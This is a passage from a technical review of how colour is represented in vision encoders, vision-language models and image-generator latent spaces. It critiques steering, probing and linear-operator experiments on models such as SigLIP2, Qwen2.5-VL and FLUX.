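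The result for the linear operator is the most informative because nothing forced its eigenvalues towards these values. If SigLIP2 had discarded the difference between red and blue, each token would have equalled its partner, and the identity matrix would have fitted perfectly. The eigenvalues near −1 show that the encoder keeps this difference and that the swap consistently reverses it. Noise may not explain all the deviations, because a feature that responds to red stop signs should weaken when the sign turns blue but need not reverse.

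The evidence that the reversed directions are perpendicular to the preserved ones is that an orthogonal matrix, which can only reverse and preserve directions at right angles to each other, works as well as an unrestricted one. Eigenvalues of 1 and −1 are not enough to show this, because an unrestricted matrix can have them while reversing a colour direction **a** and preserving a direction **p** only 53° away. Comparing the two matrices' errors on new tokens would make the evidence stronger, since different features can produce similar images.

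### How many dimensions the swap reverses

The self-inverse operator has one eigenvalue of −1 for each dimension that the swap reverses. Pixel arithmetic gives two reference points for this count. A square of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 red-minus-blue values, one per pixel. If a token were an invertible linear function of all 768 numbers in its square, the swap would reverse 256 dimensions and preserve the other 512. If the token held only the square's average colour, the swap would reverse one dimension.

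A count between 1 and 256 would therefore indicate how much detail about red and blue a token keeps within its square. A low count would support a small colour subspace, while a count near 256 would suggest that the token stores something close to a copy of the pixels, with colour mixed into the fine spatial pattern. Colour swaps would be equally convincing in either case.

In feature space, reversing an even number of perpendicular directions is a rotation, because reversing two of them turns their plane by 180°, while reversing an odd number is a reflection.

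On their project page, Allakhverdov and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues as evidence that colour changes affect only specific feature dimensions. These dimensions are eigenvectors, each of which may mix all 768 coordinates, so the result does not show that colour is confined to a few entries of each token.

### Suppressing the blue channel

Swapping colour channels loses no information, but weakening one does if it goes far enough. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a linear operator on pairs of photographs, each pair an original and a copy with its blue channel multiplied by 0.9. In RGB, this multiplication has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0.9. Repeating it leaves 66% of the blue after four steps, 43% after eight and 28% after twelve. With more steps, the repeated multiplication approaches a projection that removes blue completely, and applying that projection again changes nothing.

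They therefore predicted that each eigenvalue in feature space would either equal 1 or have a magnitude below 1, and this was true of the fitted operator. Applying the operator four, eight and twelve times gradually removed the blue from the reconstructions. After twelve applications, the result looked nearly identical to a photograph without any blue.

This eigenvalue test is easier to pass than the one for the swap. A 10% change in one channel should alter the tokens only slightly, so most eigenvalues of any good fit will be close to 1. Regression noise also tends to pull the remaining eigenvalues below 1. A stricter test would require those eigenvalues to be near 0.9, as they would be if the features varied linearly with the blue channel.

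The images do not quite match the pixel arithmetic. If each step keeps 90% of the blue, 28% should remain after twelve steps, so the result should differ from a photograph with no blue. Either the operator removes blue faster in feature space than the same steps would in pixels, or the difference is hard to see by eye.

Rescaling is a further complication because it changes more than colour. The reconstructor accepts only tokens of a fixed length, so Allakhverdov and colleagues normalised the operator's output. Suppose a token has a value of 3 along a blue direction and a combined length of 4 in all other directions, which gives it a total length of 5. Removing the blue leaves length 4, and restoring length 5 makes everything else 25% stronger.

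The swap and suppression matrices also allow a test without further fitting. Swapping red with blue, suppressing blue and then swapping back has the same effect on pixels as suppressing red. If the fitted matrices combined in the same way on new photographs, that would be good evidence that they act on a common colour subspace.

### Colouring grey photographs

Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a matrix that turns the features of a greyscale photograph into those of the colour original. No formula applied to each pixel separately can do this, because the same grey can come from many colours. Their matrix worked well for skin, trees, grass, sky and animals with a uniform natural colour. They conclude that the method is limited by how consistent an object's colours are in the real world.

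Canonical colour may explain this result, since linear probes can predict it from grey photographs. Suppose a grey token has a value of 1 along a "grass" direction and 0 along a "green" direction. A matrix that adds the first value to the second gives (1, 1), which represents green grass. Cars come in many colours, so a matrix fitted by least squares can only add something close to the average of those colours, and a red car would probably come out dull.

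Colourisation is therefore linear, but it is not confined to a colour subspace, because the new colour depends on directions that represent the kind of object. If a matrix colourises images successfully, these directions predict colour, which is evidence against colour being independent of content.

### Could the decoder be responsible?

Allakhverdov and colleagues give two reasons why the reconstructor only approximates the inverse of the encoder. The encoder may discard information that no decoder can recover, and the reconstructor may behave badly on edited features unlike any in its training data.

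On the first problem, they argue that the distortions are small and local, and that they affect all the compared reconstructions equally. The swap changes the whole image, so its effect is much larger. To address the second, they trained the reconstructor without any information about the colour operations, and on different images from those used to fit the matrices, so it cannot have learned to produce swapped colours for this experiment.

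These precautions do not remove the reconstructor's general knowledge of how things look. The swap turns skin bluish and blue skies orange, and a decoder that relied on this knowledge would restore the usual colours, so its bias is unlikely to explain a successful swap. For colourisation, the same bias favours the expected result. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder coloured trees, grass and sky, among other things, from features without any colour. The appropriate control is a reconstruction from the unedited grey features, which would show that the matrix supplied the colour if it came out grey.

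The comparisons are also weak because both images in each one come from the same reconstructor. If it ignores some directions in feature space, an edited token could differ from the real one along those directions and still produce the same picture. Measuring the distance between the two tokens would reveal this error. Dividing that distance by the distance between the original token and its partner would show how much of the change the matrix reproduces.

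A later version of the work, *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (WACV 2026), adds experiments with VLMs. According to its abstract, these experiments confirm that swaps in feature space lead to semantic colour changes in the reconstructions. A VLM's colour judgments can supplement comparison by eye and yield a score. However, testing whether red became blue does not measure changes in layout, and the abstract mentions no spatial control. One such control would be to run an object detector on both reconstructions and compare the positions and outlines it finds.

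### "Rather than spatial transformations"

Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that orthogonal rotations, "rather than spatial transformations", control how the encoder represents colour, and *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* repeats this contrast. Their experiments do not test the contrast, because every operator they fitted acted on each token separately and so could not have moved an object to another part of the image.

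The reconstructor also receives the tokens already arranged in a grid, so it can put each part of the image in the right place even if the edit has damaged the position information inside the tokens. The reconstruction should therefore keep the same layout whether or not the encoder separates colour from position.

The successful swap does support disentanglement in one sense, because the same colour operation works at every position. Different positions might have needed different matrices, since skies are usually at the top of a photograph and ground at the bottom. Reporting the error at each grid position would show how uniform the operation is.

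The evidence that colour and position are orthogonal is much weaker. If a token were exactly the sum of a colour part and a position part, a perfect orthogonal fit would require the differences between positions to be perpendicular to the colour change, but a fit that only looks good to the eye would not.

Suppose the red-minus-blue value along **a** ranges from −2 to 2, the position value along **p** ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and **a** · **p** = 0.6. The best orthogonal matrix then reverses a direction very close to **a**. It also reverses the small part of the position vector that lies along **a**, which is at most 0.12. This causes an error of up to 0.24 in a colour value that can change by 4. The error would be a slight tint that varies across the image, which a viewer could easily miss even though **a** and **p** are far from perpendicular.

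The swap also reverses only the difference between red and blue. Position could overlap with lightness, or with the axis between green and magenta, without affecting the fit. Testing the whole colour subspace requires operators that change all three components.

Orthogonal matrices are not specific to colour either. Mirroring each 16 by 16 square left to right, in place, is a spatial change, but in pixel space it only reorders the square's 768 numbers. Its matrix is therefore orthogonal and self-inverse, with half its eigenvalues at 1 and half at −1. An experimenter could fit a token-wise matrix to this change, as for the colour swap. If both worked equally well, the finding would concern local edits in general, but if only the colour swap worked, the claim about colour would be much stronger.

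Swapping colours across the whole photograph also makes the task easier, because each token's surroundings change in the same way. A token for grey road can contain a trace of red from a nearby car, but the car turns blue in the copy, so the matching token there contains a trace of blue. Recolouring only the car would be harder, because editing only the tokens over the car would leave the red trace in the road tokens.

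Rathjens and colleagues found evidence that such traces may be small in a supervised ViT. They replaced 20% of its tokens with noise before the encoder's attention layers and reconstructed the image from the output. The noise appeared only in the replaced tokens' squares, and the other squares seemed unaffected. In DETR, the replaced tokens blended into the rest of the image. The ViT result suggests that editing a single object's tokens could work in some ViTs, but the experiment used noise, not colour, and did not include SigLIP2.

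An encoder's features can also encode spatial changes linearly. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) describes linear probes that take the pooled features of an image of a handwritten character and of a rotated copy, and identify the angle of rotation. Accuracy was 78.3% for SigLIP, 83.1% for CLIP and 93.3% for DINOv2, compared with 11.1% by chance. These probes are not a spatial counterpart of the swap operator, because identifying an angle from two images is easier than rotating an image by editing its features. But the results show that linear structure alone does not distinguish colour from spatial properties.

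### Training an encoder to have a colour operator

A developer could train an encoder to have an orthogonal colour operator instead of looking for one afterwards. An encoder f is equivariant to a colour change g if there is one matrix Q such that

f(g(x)) = Q f(x)

for every image x. Training with colour jitter encourages the special case Q = I, in which the features ignore the change. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) belongs to research on the more general case, in which the features change by a rotation.

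Training for this property does not require knowing Q. Orthogonal matrices preserve dot products, so for any two images x and y,

f(g(x)) · f(g(y)) = f(x) · f(y).

Conversely, if this equation holds for every pair in a set of images, including each image paired with itself, some orthogonal matrix maps all their original features to the changed ones. A developer can therefore penalise any difference between the equation's two sides. If the features of two photographs have a dot product of 0.7, swapping red and blue in both photographs should leave it at 0.7.

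This penalty alone would not make the encoder preserve colour, because an encoder that discards colour also satisfies the equation. Training needs a second objective that rewards keeping colour, such as reconstructing the image or predicting which colour change the developer applied.

The penalty's effect also depends on which vectors it compares. If it compares only whole-image vectors, it does not directly constrain how the patch tokens represent position. Comparing patch tokens from different positions is a stronger constraint. If each token is the sum of a colour part and a position part, preserving every dot product forces the colour change to be perpendicular to the differences between positions. Training with this penalty would directly encourage the orthogonality that the red-blue swap leaves uncertain.

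## Steering vision-language models along colour vectors

A VLM answers in words, so an experimenter can edit its image tokens along a colour direction and then ask what colour an object is. Researchers call such edits steering. If the answer changes from red to blue, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. Probes and reconstructions do not provide this evidence.

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues steered the open VLMs Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They edited the image tokens after the learned projection, where the tokens enter the language model. A 448 by 448 pixel image gives 256 tokens at that point, each with 3,584 numbers in Qwen, 4,096 in InternVL and 3,840 in Gemma. The colour directions they found therefore belong to the language model's input space and may differ from those in the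 encoder's features.

### Three ways to obtain a concept vector

The attention probe is a classifier that detects whether a colour is present anywhere in an image. It has one learned vector **u** per colour, which it uses twice. It first gives each token **h**ₜ a weight

αₜ = exp(**h**ₜ · **u**) / Σⱼ exp(**h**ⱼ · **u**),

so that tokens with a high value along **u** count most. It then takes the weighted average of the tokens, computes the dot product of that average with **u**, and converts the result into a probability. The concept vector is **u** scaled to length 1. Savietto and colleagues trained these probes on images of many coloured shapes.

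The PCA-regularised probe uses principal component analysis (PCA) to remove part of each probe vector. Six colours and six shapes make 36 combinations, each with its own probe vector. If each vector were the sum of a colour part and a shape part, the 36 vectors would vary in only ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. PCA finds the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, and the method discards everything outside those directions.

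The centroid method, which needs no classifier, averages the tokens that cover objects of one colour, subtracts the average of all tokens, and scales the result to length 1. Each image used for this method contained a single shape in one of 81 positions. Every colour appeared in the same positions, so position should not account for differences between the colour averages.

### What the edit does to a token

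To change colour A into colour B, Savietto and colleagues apply the same formula to every token **h**, with unit vectors **v**ₐ and **v**ᵦ for the two colours:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**ₐ)**v**ₐ + (**h** · **v**ₐ)**v**ᵦ.

The edit removes the token's component along A and adds an equal amount along B. Its strength therefore depends on how much of colour A the token already has, rather than on a value the experimenter chooses.

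Suppose a token has a value of 2 along the red vector **v**ₐ, which has a cosine of 0.3 with the blue vector **v**ᵦ. Removing the red component reduces that value to 0, but adding 2**v**ᵦ raises it to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 because the two vectors overlap. This residue is harmless if the token was exactly 2**v**ₐ, because the edit turns it into 2**v**ᵦ, and any blue token of that strength has a value of 0.6 along red.

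Overlap between colour vectors is a bigger problem for other objects in the image. If purple also has a cosine of 0.3 with red, a purple token of strength 2 has a value of 0.6 along red, although its colour part is entirely purple. The edit therefore removes 0.6**v**ₐ from this token and adds 0.6**v**ᵦ, so a change meant for a red object also makes the purple one bluer.

The edit multiplies each token by the matrix I + (**v**ᵦ − **v**ₐ)**v**ₐᵀ, whose determinant is the cosine between the two colour vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, the determinant is 0 and the edit cannot be undone, because red and blue tokens both become blue. In contrast, a second swap can undo the red-blue swap that Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted to SigLIP2.

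### Recolouring objects in photographs

For the main test, Savietto and colleagues collected 60 photographs of single objects, ten for each of six colours. They kept the photographs in which the model named the object's colour correctly, replaced that colour with each of the other five, and asked the model to name the colour again. This gave up to 300 edits per model. An edit succeeded if the model answered with the new colour, and a more specific answer such as "lime" counted as a failure.

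| Concept vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| PCA-regularised probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Plain attention probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |

The centroids came from flat shapes with a single RGB value for each colour, but steering with them also worked on photographs with shadows and many shades. When Savietto and colleagues asked Qwen to describe a photograph of a red rose and steered it from red to blue, it described a blue rose in fluent text.

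The success rates are strong evidence that these directions affect the models' answers about colour. They are weaker evidence that the edit recoloured the object specifically, because the edit changed all 256 tokens and each photograph had one main object. A model that detected more blue anywhere in the image might have given the same answer.

Shape was much harder to steer by the same method. In photographs of objects with a recognisable shape, centroids changed the model's answer to the new shape in 19.7% of cases for Qwen, 1.1% for InternVL and 25.8% for Gemma. Success also depended heavily on the original shape, and in Qwen edits worked for 86% of stars but 1% of squares. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a drawn square or circle represents the shapes of real things poorly, since a pool can be round without being a circle. Colour directions therefore transfer more easily than shape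 directions from drawings to photographs, but this doesn't show that the models represent shape less linearly.

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

The plain probes detected colours in new synthetic images with at least 99.6% accuracy in all three models. In Qwen and Gemma, however, the probes' vectors changed the answer in only 3.7% of cases. Editing along a direction may therefore have little effect on the model, even if colour can be read from it almost perfectly.

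The direction that best separates two groups in a probe depends on how the features vary within each group. Suppose red tokens differ from others by 1 on average along a redness direction and by 0 along a lightness direction. Suppose also that both values have a variance of 1 within each group, and a correlation of 0.8 because bright light raises them together. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the lightness value cancels noise from the lighting, which reduces the variance of the score within each group from 1 to 0.36. But this direction is 39° from redness, so moving a token along it makes the token darker as well as redder.

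The difference between the group averages is (1, 0), which is the change an editor wants. In general, if the within-group covariance matrix is Σ and the mean difference is **d**, the best classifier has weights Σ⁻¹**d**, and multiplying them by Σ recovers **d**. The centroid method uses averages in the same way, apart from a shared offset and a change of scale.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this explanation in three language models. They compared the steering effects of directions ranging from a regularised version of Σ⁻¹**d** to **d**, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with directions closer to **d** than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger steering effect than the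 mean difference, **d**, although this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. The experiments used no images, so they support the general explanation but do not test it for colour.

The steering formula may also put probe vectors at a disadvantage. It uses the vector for colour A both to measure the colour and to remove it. If that vector has a cosine c with the true colour direction, the edit removes only a fraction c² of the colour. For the direction 39° away, c² is 0.61. At a cosine of 0.2, it is 0.04, and the token would hardly change. Some of the probes' failures could therefore come from edits that were too weak. Scaling the edits from each method to the same size would show how many.

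The training images also differed, since the probes were trained on crowded scenes and the centroids came from images of single shapes. However, a further experiment on colour-shape pairs suggests that this difference is not the whole explanation.

### Steering colour and shape together

Savietto and colleagues made a vector for each of the 36 colour-shape combinations and tried to turn one object into another in images of several objects. An image might contain a red square and a yellow circle, but no blue triangle. The model first had to answer correctly which of the three were present, both in this image and in a version with a real blue triangle in place of the red square. The researchers then edited the original image's tokens from "red square" to "blue triangle". The edit counted as a success if the model answered that there was a blue triangle, that there was no red square, and that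 the yellow circle was still there.

| Concept vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| PCA-regularised attention probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Probe on averaged tokens | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The averaged-token probe takes a mean over the image instead of using attention weights, but is trained in the same way on the same kind of images. In Qwen it detected objects less accurately than the attention probe (88.3% compared with 99.9%), yet its vectors steered the model in 53.5% of cases, while the attention probe's vectors never did. The gains in the other two models were small, so the choice of probe does not fully explain the steering results.

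The third object makes this test stricter than the one on photographs, because an edit that simply damaged the image tokens would probably change the answer about that object too. But that object never shared a colour or shape with the other two, so its vector should overlap little with theirs. A red circle would be a harder control, since an edit that removes "red square" should also remove part of what the two have in common. Many images did contain objects that shared a feature with the red square, but the test included no questions about them.

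### Do colour and shape have separate parts?

In Gemma, the cosines between the 36 vectors fell into three groups that did not overlap, according to whether the two objects had the same colour, the same shape or neither in common. Pairs with neither in common were the least similar. Savietto and colleagues report the same structure in Qwen and InternVL, and conclude that colour and shape factorise into independent dimensions.

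The additive code that theory predicts for separable attributes would produce this pattern. Suppose each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, which are perpendicular and equal in length. If the six colour parts are spread evenly around zero, any two of them have a cosine of −0.2, and likewise for shapes. Two red objects of different shapes then have a cosine of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, while objects with nothing in common have −0.2. If each combination of colour and shape instead had an unrelated vector, all pairs would have about the same cosine.

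The pattern doesn't show that each vector is only the sum of a colour part and a shape part, though. If each vector also had a part unique to its combination, as long as each of the other two and perpendicular to everything else, the cosines would be 0.27 and −0.13, still clearly separate. A third of each vector's squared length would come from neither colour nor shape. Fitting the sums directly and reporting the error would measure this part. The result for PCA-regularised probes is also weak evidence, because that method keeps only the dimensions that an additive code would need.

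In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL represents objects with shared colour and shape components or with a separate vector for each combination. They placed single objects at random positions and correlated the similarities between their embeddings with the ideal pattern for each possibility. The correlation was 0.93 for shared components and 0.63 for separate vectors. This agrees with the results on concept vectors, and other models and layers behaved similarly.

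### The circle of hues

To examine colour more finely, Savietto and colleagues computed centroid vectors for 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV hue circle. Every image showed one square in the centre. The vectors formed a closed loop in the order of the hues, but the greens lay close together. The pattern of similarities between the vectors was nearly the same in the three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between models.

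Savietto and colleagues interpret the cluster of greens as an effect of language, since one word covers all these hues, but their conclusion leaves open whether the language model's vocabulary causes the structure. The cluster could also arise because equal steps in HSV hue do not look equal to the eye. Hues from about 90° to 150° all look green to most people, so an encoder that followed perceived colour differences would also place them close together. Comparing the vectors with CIELAB distances as well as HSV would help to separate the two explanations.

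The loop also appears to occupy more than two dimensions. For evenly spaced hues on a flat circle, similarity falls steadily from 1 for identical hues to −1 for opposite ones. In the VLMs, it fell over roughly the first 90°, reached a minimum, and then rose again for more distant hues. Uneven spacing could produce some of this rise, and so could a loop that bends out of its plane. For example, if hue θ lies at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), two hues separated by Δ have a cosine similarity of (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2. This is −0.56 at 104° and 0 at 180°, so red would be more similar to cyan than to a yellowish green.

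The 100 images, like a set of colour chips, can't show whether the loop stays the same across positions. The steering tests used only six of the hues and did not check whether a token can be moved smoothly from one hue to the next.

### Overlapping vectors and errors with several objects

Psychologists call it a binding error when an observer correctly detects the colours and shapes in an image but combines them wrongly, such as by reporting a red circle when the image contains a red square and a green circle. Savietto and colleagues tested whether overlap between concept vectors predicts such errors, using images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" For each image, they computed the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of any other object, then grouped the images by this value.

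Accuracy fell as the overlap rose. When the target was present, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.90 in Qwen and InternVL and −0.97 in Gemma. When it was absent, the correlation was −0.83 in Qwen, −0.88 in InternVL and −0.69 in Gemma. Similar objects made the models miss targets and also report targets that were absent.

These correlations are between group averages, so they overstate how well overlap predicts the answer for a single image. The vectors of two objects also overlap mainly when the objects share a colour or shape. The result therefore shows that search is harder among objects that share a feature with the target, but not that the angles between vectors predict anything further. Comparing only objects that share exactly one feature would test whether they do.

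Haputhanthri and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, its attention to other objects went mostly to those that shared a feature with the target. This is a possible mechanism for binding errors. Training VLMs to write the coordinates of objects one by one eliminated these errors, so overlapping vectors may cause errors mainly when a model has to process many objects at once.

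Savietto and colleagues also used a task with a finer range of colours. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 labelled squares was most similar to a query colour. The researchers measured the models' confidence as the score of the chosen answer minus the average score of the others. They compared this with how much more similar the chosen colour was to the query than the other colours were.

| Measure of similarity | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
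|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, concept vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence, HSV hue | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Answers predicted correctly, concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Answers predicted correctly, HSV hue | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

The concept vectors predicted confidence clearly better than hue did, but predicted the answer itself only about as well as hue. HSV hue is a weak baseline for perceived similarity, and there is no comparison with CIELAB here either.

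### Edits to one object's tokens

These steering experiments test layout only indirectly. The edit is applied to each token separately, as in the red-blue swap, and the questions were about colours and whether objects were present, not where they were. Averaging over 81 positions also cannot remove any real overlap between colour and position.

If the colour vectors overlap with a position direction **p**, the edit would change a token's value along **p** by (**h** · **v**ₐ)(**v**ᵦ · **p** − **v**ₐ · **p**). For example, if red has a dot product of 0.3 with **p** and blue has 0.1, changing red to blue shifts a token with a red value of 2 by −0.4 along **p**. The edit could also affect background tokens, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports hold some of the information about object order. A direct test would be to ask each model where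 the recoloured object was, before and after the edit.

An edit confined to one object is closer to what an engineer would want. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, made such edits in newer VLMs, including Qwen3-VL. They took 64 photographs, each with two suitable objects, and recoloured one object at a time from red to blue. They ran both versions of each photograph through the encoder, then replaced only the original's tokens over the recoloured object with those from the recoloured version. They asked the model for the colour of that object and, as a control, asked about the other.

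The models in this study receive image tokens at the language model's input and again at several deeper layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, replacing the tokens at the input changed the answer to blue for 81 of 124 edited objects and changed one answer about a control object. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it changed the answer for 93 of 126 edited objects and again for one control. Replacing only the tokens for the deeper layers changed no answers in either model. In the original DeepStack model, which introduced this design, replacing the tokens for the deeper layers changed 80 of 128 answers, while replacing those at the input changed six. A colour vector applied only at the input would therefore probably have little effect on that model.

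In Qwen3-VL, an object's own tokens usually hold enough colour information to determine the answer, and recolouring them rarely affects another object. Traces of the original colour in the surrounding tokens could explain some of the failures. Du and colleagues also placed the replacement tokens over the wrong shape in synthetic images of two shapes. The models' scores then shifted most for the question about the shape at that position. This pattern reversed when the two shapes swapped places, so the colour information attached to whichever object was at the edited position.

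Replacement tokens carry every difference between the two versions of the photograph, combined differently in each token, so the success of these edits doesn't show that one fixed blue-minus-red vector would work. The same photographs could be used to test this by averaging the differences over many objects and adding the average to the tokens of an object that was left out of it.

Steering may also change a model's answer to a colour question without changing the colour it represents. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes a "reference vector", the difference between an object's tokens when the question refers to that object and when it does not. This vector represents which objects the question is about, rather than their colour. In one example, adding it to the tokens of a blue cross led a model to answer that there were two green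 shapes. Asking for the object's colour in several ways, or also asking how many shapes are blue, would help to distinguish this effect from a change in the represented colour.

### Colour steering in CLIP

Averaging embeddings does not always give useful colour vectors. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tried to steer CLIP's embedding of a whole image. Their images showed ten colour words in ten ink colours, such as "RED" in blue. To change the ink colour, they subtracted the average embedding of all images with the original ink and added the average for the new one. They used the same method to change the word. They counted an edit as successful if the new embedding was closer to a text naming the new colour or word than to one naming the original.

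Word edits succeeded in 100% of cases, while ink edits succeeded in 36.67% and had almost no average effect. The colour vectors were less than half as long as the word vectors (2.99 versus 6.36), and their average cosine with each other was about 0.79. At that length and cosine, two colour vectors differ by only about 1.9, so replacing one colour with another was a small change. Part of their overlap probably comes from features common to all the images. Subtracting one colour's vector from another's cancels that part, so the overlap alone doesn't explain why most ink edits failed.

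The images were also unusually difficult for CLIP. Without any edit, it chose the correct ink colour in only 20% of cases when the word named a different colour, compared with about 78% when scrambled letters replaced the words. The result therefore applies to images where colour competes with text, and a test on objects without writing might give a different result. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could miss colour information spread more widely across the embedding.

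CLIP also has trouble with colour in images without text. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that when the object was grey and the background coloured, or the reverse, CLIP did not assign the correct colour word to the grey part. CLIP's single vector per image has to combine the colours of all regions, whereas a VLM receives separate tokens for each. This could be one reason averaged colour vectors worked so much better in VLMs.

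### Sparse features and other ways to steer

Sparse autoencoders find many candidate directions without labels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that 10% to 15% of the features in CLIP's deeper layers can steer its output, and that these cover more than ten times as many concepts as single neurons. The rest may have no effect by themselves, or may need to change together with other features.

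*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows how an edit to every patch in DINOv2 can have a local effect. Suppressing a feature that responds to cars removed the cars from a map of predicted object labels, and suppressing one for paintings removed a painting. The rest of each map hardly changed. If a feature is inactive over the road, suppressing it changes nothing there. The colour edits of Savietto and colleagues can also change tokens that aren't the target colour, because a token can have a nonzero value along the red vector without being red.

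These examples concern objects. A comparable experiment for colour would suppress a feature for red and activate one for blue at the same patches. Hue would need several features, because sparse autoencoders usually don't allow negative activations, and covering every direction in a plane without negative values takes at least three vectors. A feature labelled "red" would therefore probably respond to a range of hues, and a small change of hue would require adjusting two or more features together.

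Colour vectors can also come from text. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) derives them from words in sentences, such as "red" in a sentence about a red car, and uses them to change how a model interprets images. This works only if the language model represents a colour word and the same colour in an image along similar directions.

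Mean-difference steering also works in newer VLMs, but the evidence so far concerns concepts other than colour. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested it in six models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Averaged over the models, the best success rates were 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts. Their vectors came from the last token of the whole input instead of the image tokens, so a colour result from this method would not show where in the image the change took place.

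## Colour subspaces in the latent spaces of image generators

Image generators show the effect of a colour edit more directly than a VLM's answers do, because their decoder turns the edited vectors into an image. Most text-to-image models generate a small grid of vectors, called a latent, instead of pixels. A variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder and decoder are trained together, converts images to latents and back. For a 512 by 512 image, Stable Diffusion's VAE produces a 64 by 64 grid with four channels, which has 1/48 as many numbers as the image.

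The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the latent, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues explain that these VAEs are trained mainly for accurate reconstruction. A second term pulls latents towards a standard normal distribution, but its weight is only about one millionth. Wrong colours make the reconstruction worse, so the latent has to encode surface colour.

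Encoders such as DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are not trained to reconstruct images. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) used a small decoder to reconstruct a few images from each layer of DINOv3-L. Pixel accuracy fell from 40.95 decibels at the first layer to 28.09 at the last, so the squared error grew about 19-fold. In *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), reconstructions from frozen DINOv3 features were noticeably worse in colour and fine detail until a second encoder supplied the missing information.

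However, *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that decoders trained on frozen encoders reconstructed images better than Stable Diffusion's VAE, as measured by rFID. This metric compares the overall statistics of many reconstructions with those of the originals, so a car in slightly the wrong red would hardly affect it. The results are therefore compatible, and they also mean that a finding about a VAE need not apply to DINO or CLIP.

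### Three dimensions of colour in FLUX

In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues looked for colour in the VAE of the text-to-image model FLUX.1. They encoded 400 solid-colour images, averaged each image's patch vectors, and applied PCA to the 400 averages. The first three components accounted for 100% of the variance.

The PCA result shows that the 400 colours lie on a flat three-dimensional surface in FLUX, so colour occupies a linear subspace. Any encoder would place them on a three-dimensional surface, because a colour is three numbers, but that surface could have curved through many more dimensions, as a line of greys can curve through a plane.

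Within this subspace, the colours form a double cone like the one in HSL, with the first component as its lightness axis. The VAEs of three other generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, gave similar shapes, and three components again accounted for 100% of the variance.

A linear copy of RGB would look much the same, so the encoder need not have learned anything about hue to produce this resemblance to HSL. If the RGB cube stands on its black corner with white directly above, the greys form a vertical axis, the six most saturated colours surround it, and the cube narrows to a point at both ends. But red, green and blue are a third of the way up the cube and yellow, cyan and magenta two thirds, whereas all six are halfway up HSL's double cone. Measuring those heights in FLUX's latent space would show which description fits it better.

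### Converting latent coordinates to hue, saturation and lightness

Pach and colleagues convert between the colour subspace and HSL with eight reference points: black, white and the six saturated hues from red to magenta. To find the colour of a patch, they use three steps:

1. **Lightness.** Project the patch onto the line from black to white. Lightness *l* is the distance from black to this projection, divided by the distance from black to white.
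2. **Hue.** Measure the patch's angle around the black-white axis, and interpolate between the two nearest reference hues.
3. **Saturation.** Divide the patch's distance from the axis by the largest distance that the double cone allows at that lightness, R(1 − |2*l* − 1|), where R is the radius at the widest point.

Suppose black is at height 0, white is at height 10 and R is 4. A patch at height 6 has a lightness of 0.6. At that height the cone's radius is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so a patch 1.6 from the axis has a saturation of 50%. The reference hues need not be evenly spaced. If yellow is 80° from red in the latent space and the patch is 20° from red towards yellow, it is a quarter of the way there, which gives an HSL hue of 15°. Reversing these steps converts an HSL colour into latent coordinates.

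FLUX generates an image in 50 steps, starting from random noise. The patches begin near mid-grey in the colour subspace and move outwards as their colours form. Pach and colleagues used 26 images of plain walls to measure the average and spread of the coordinates at each step, then rescaled unfinished latents to match the last step. On the first axis, for example, the spread was 0.52 at step 9 and 4.94 at step 50, so they multiplied differences from the average at step 9 by about 9.4.

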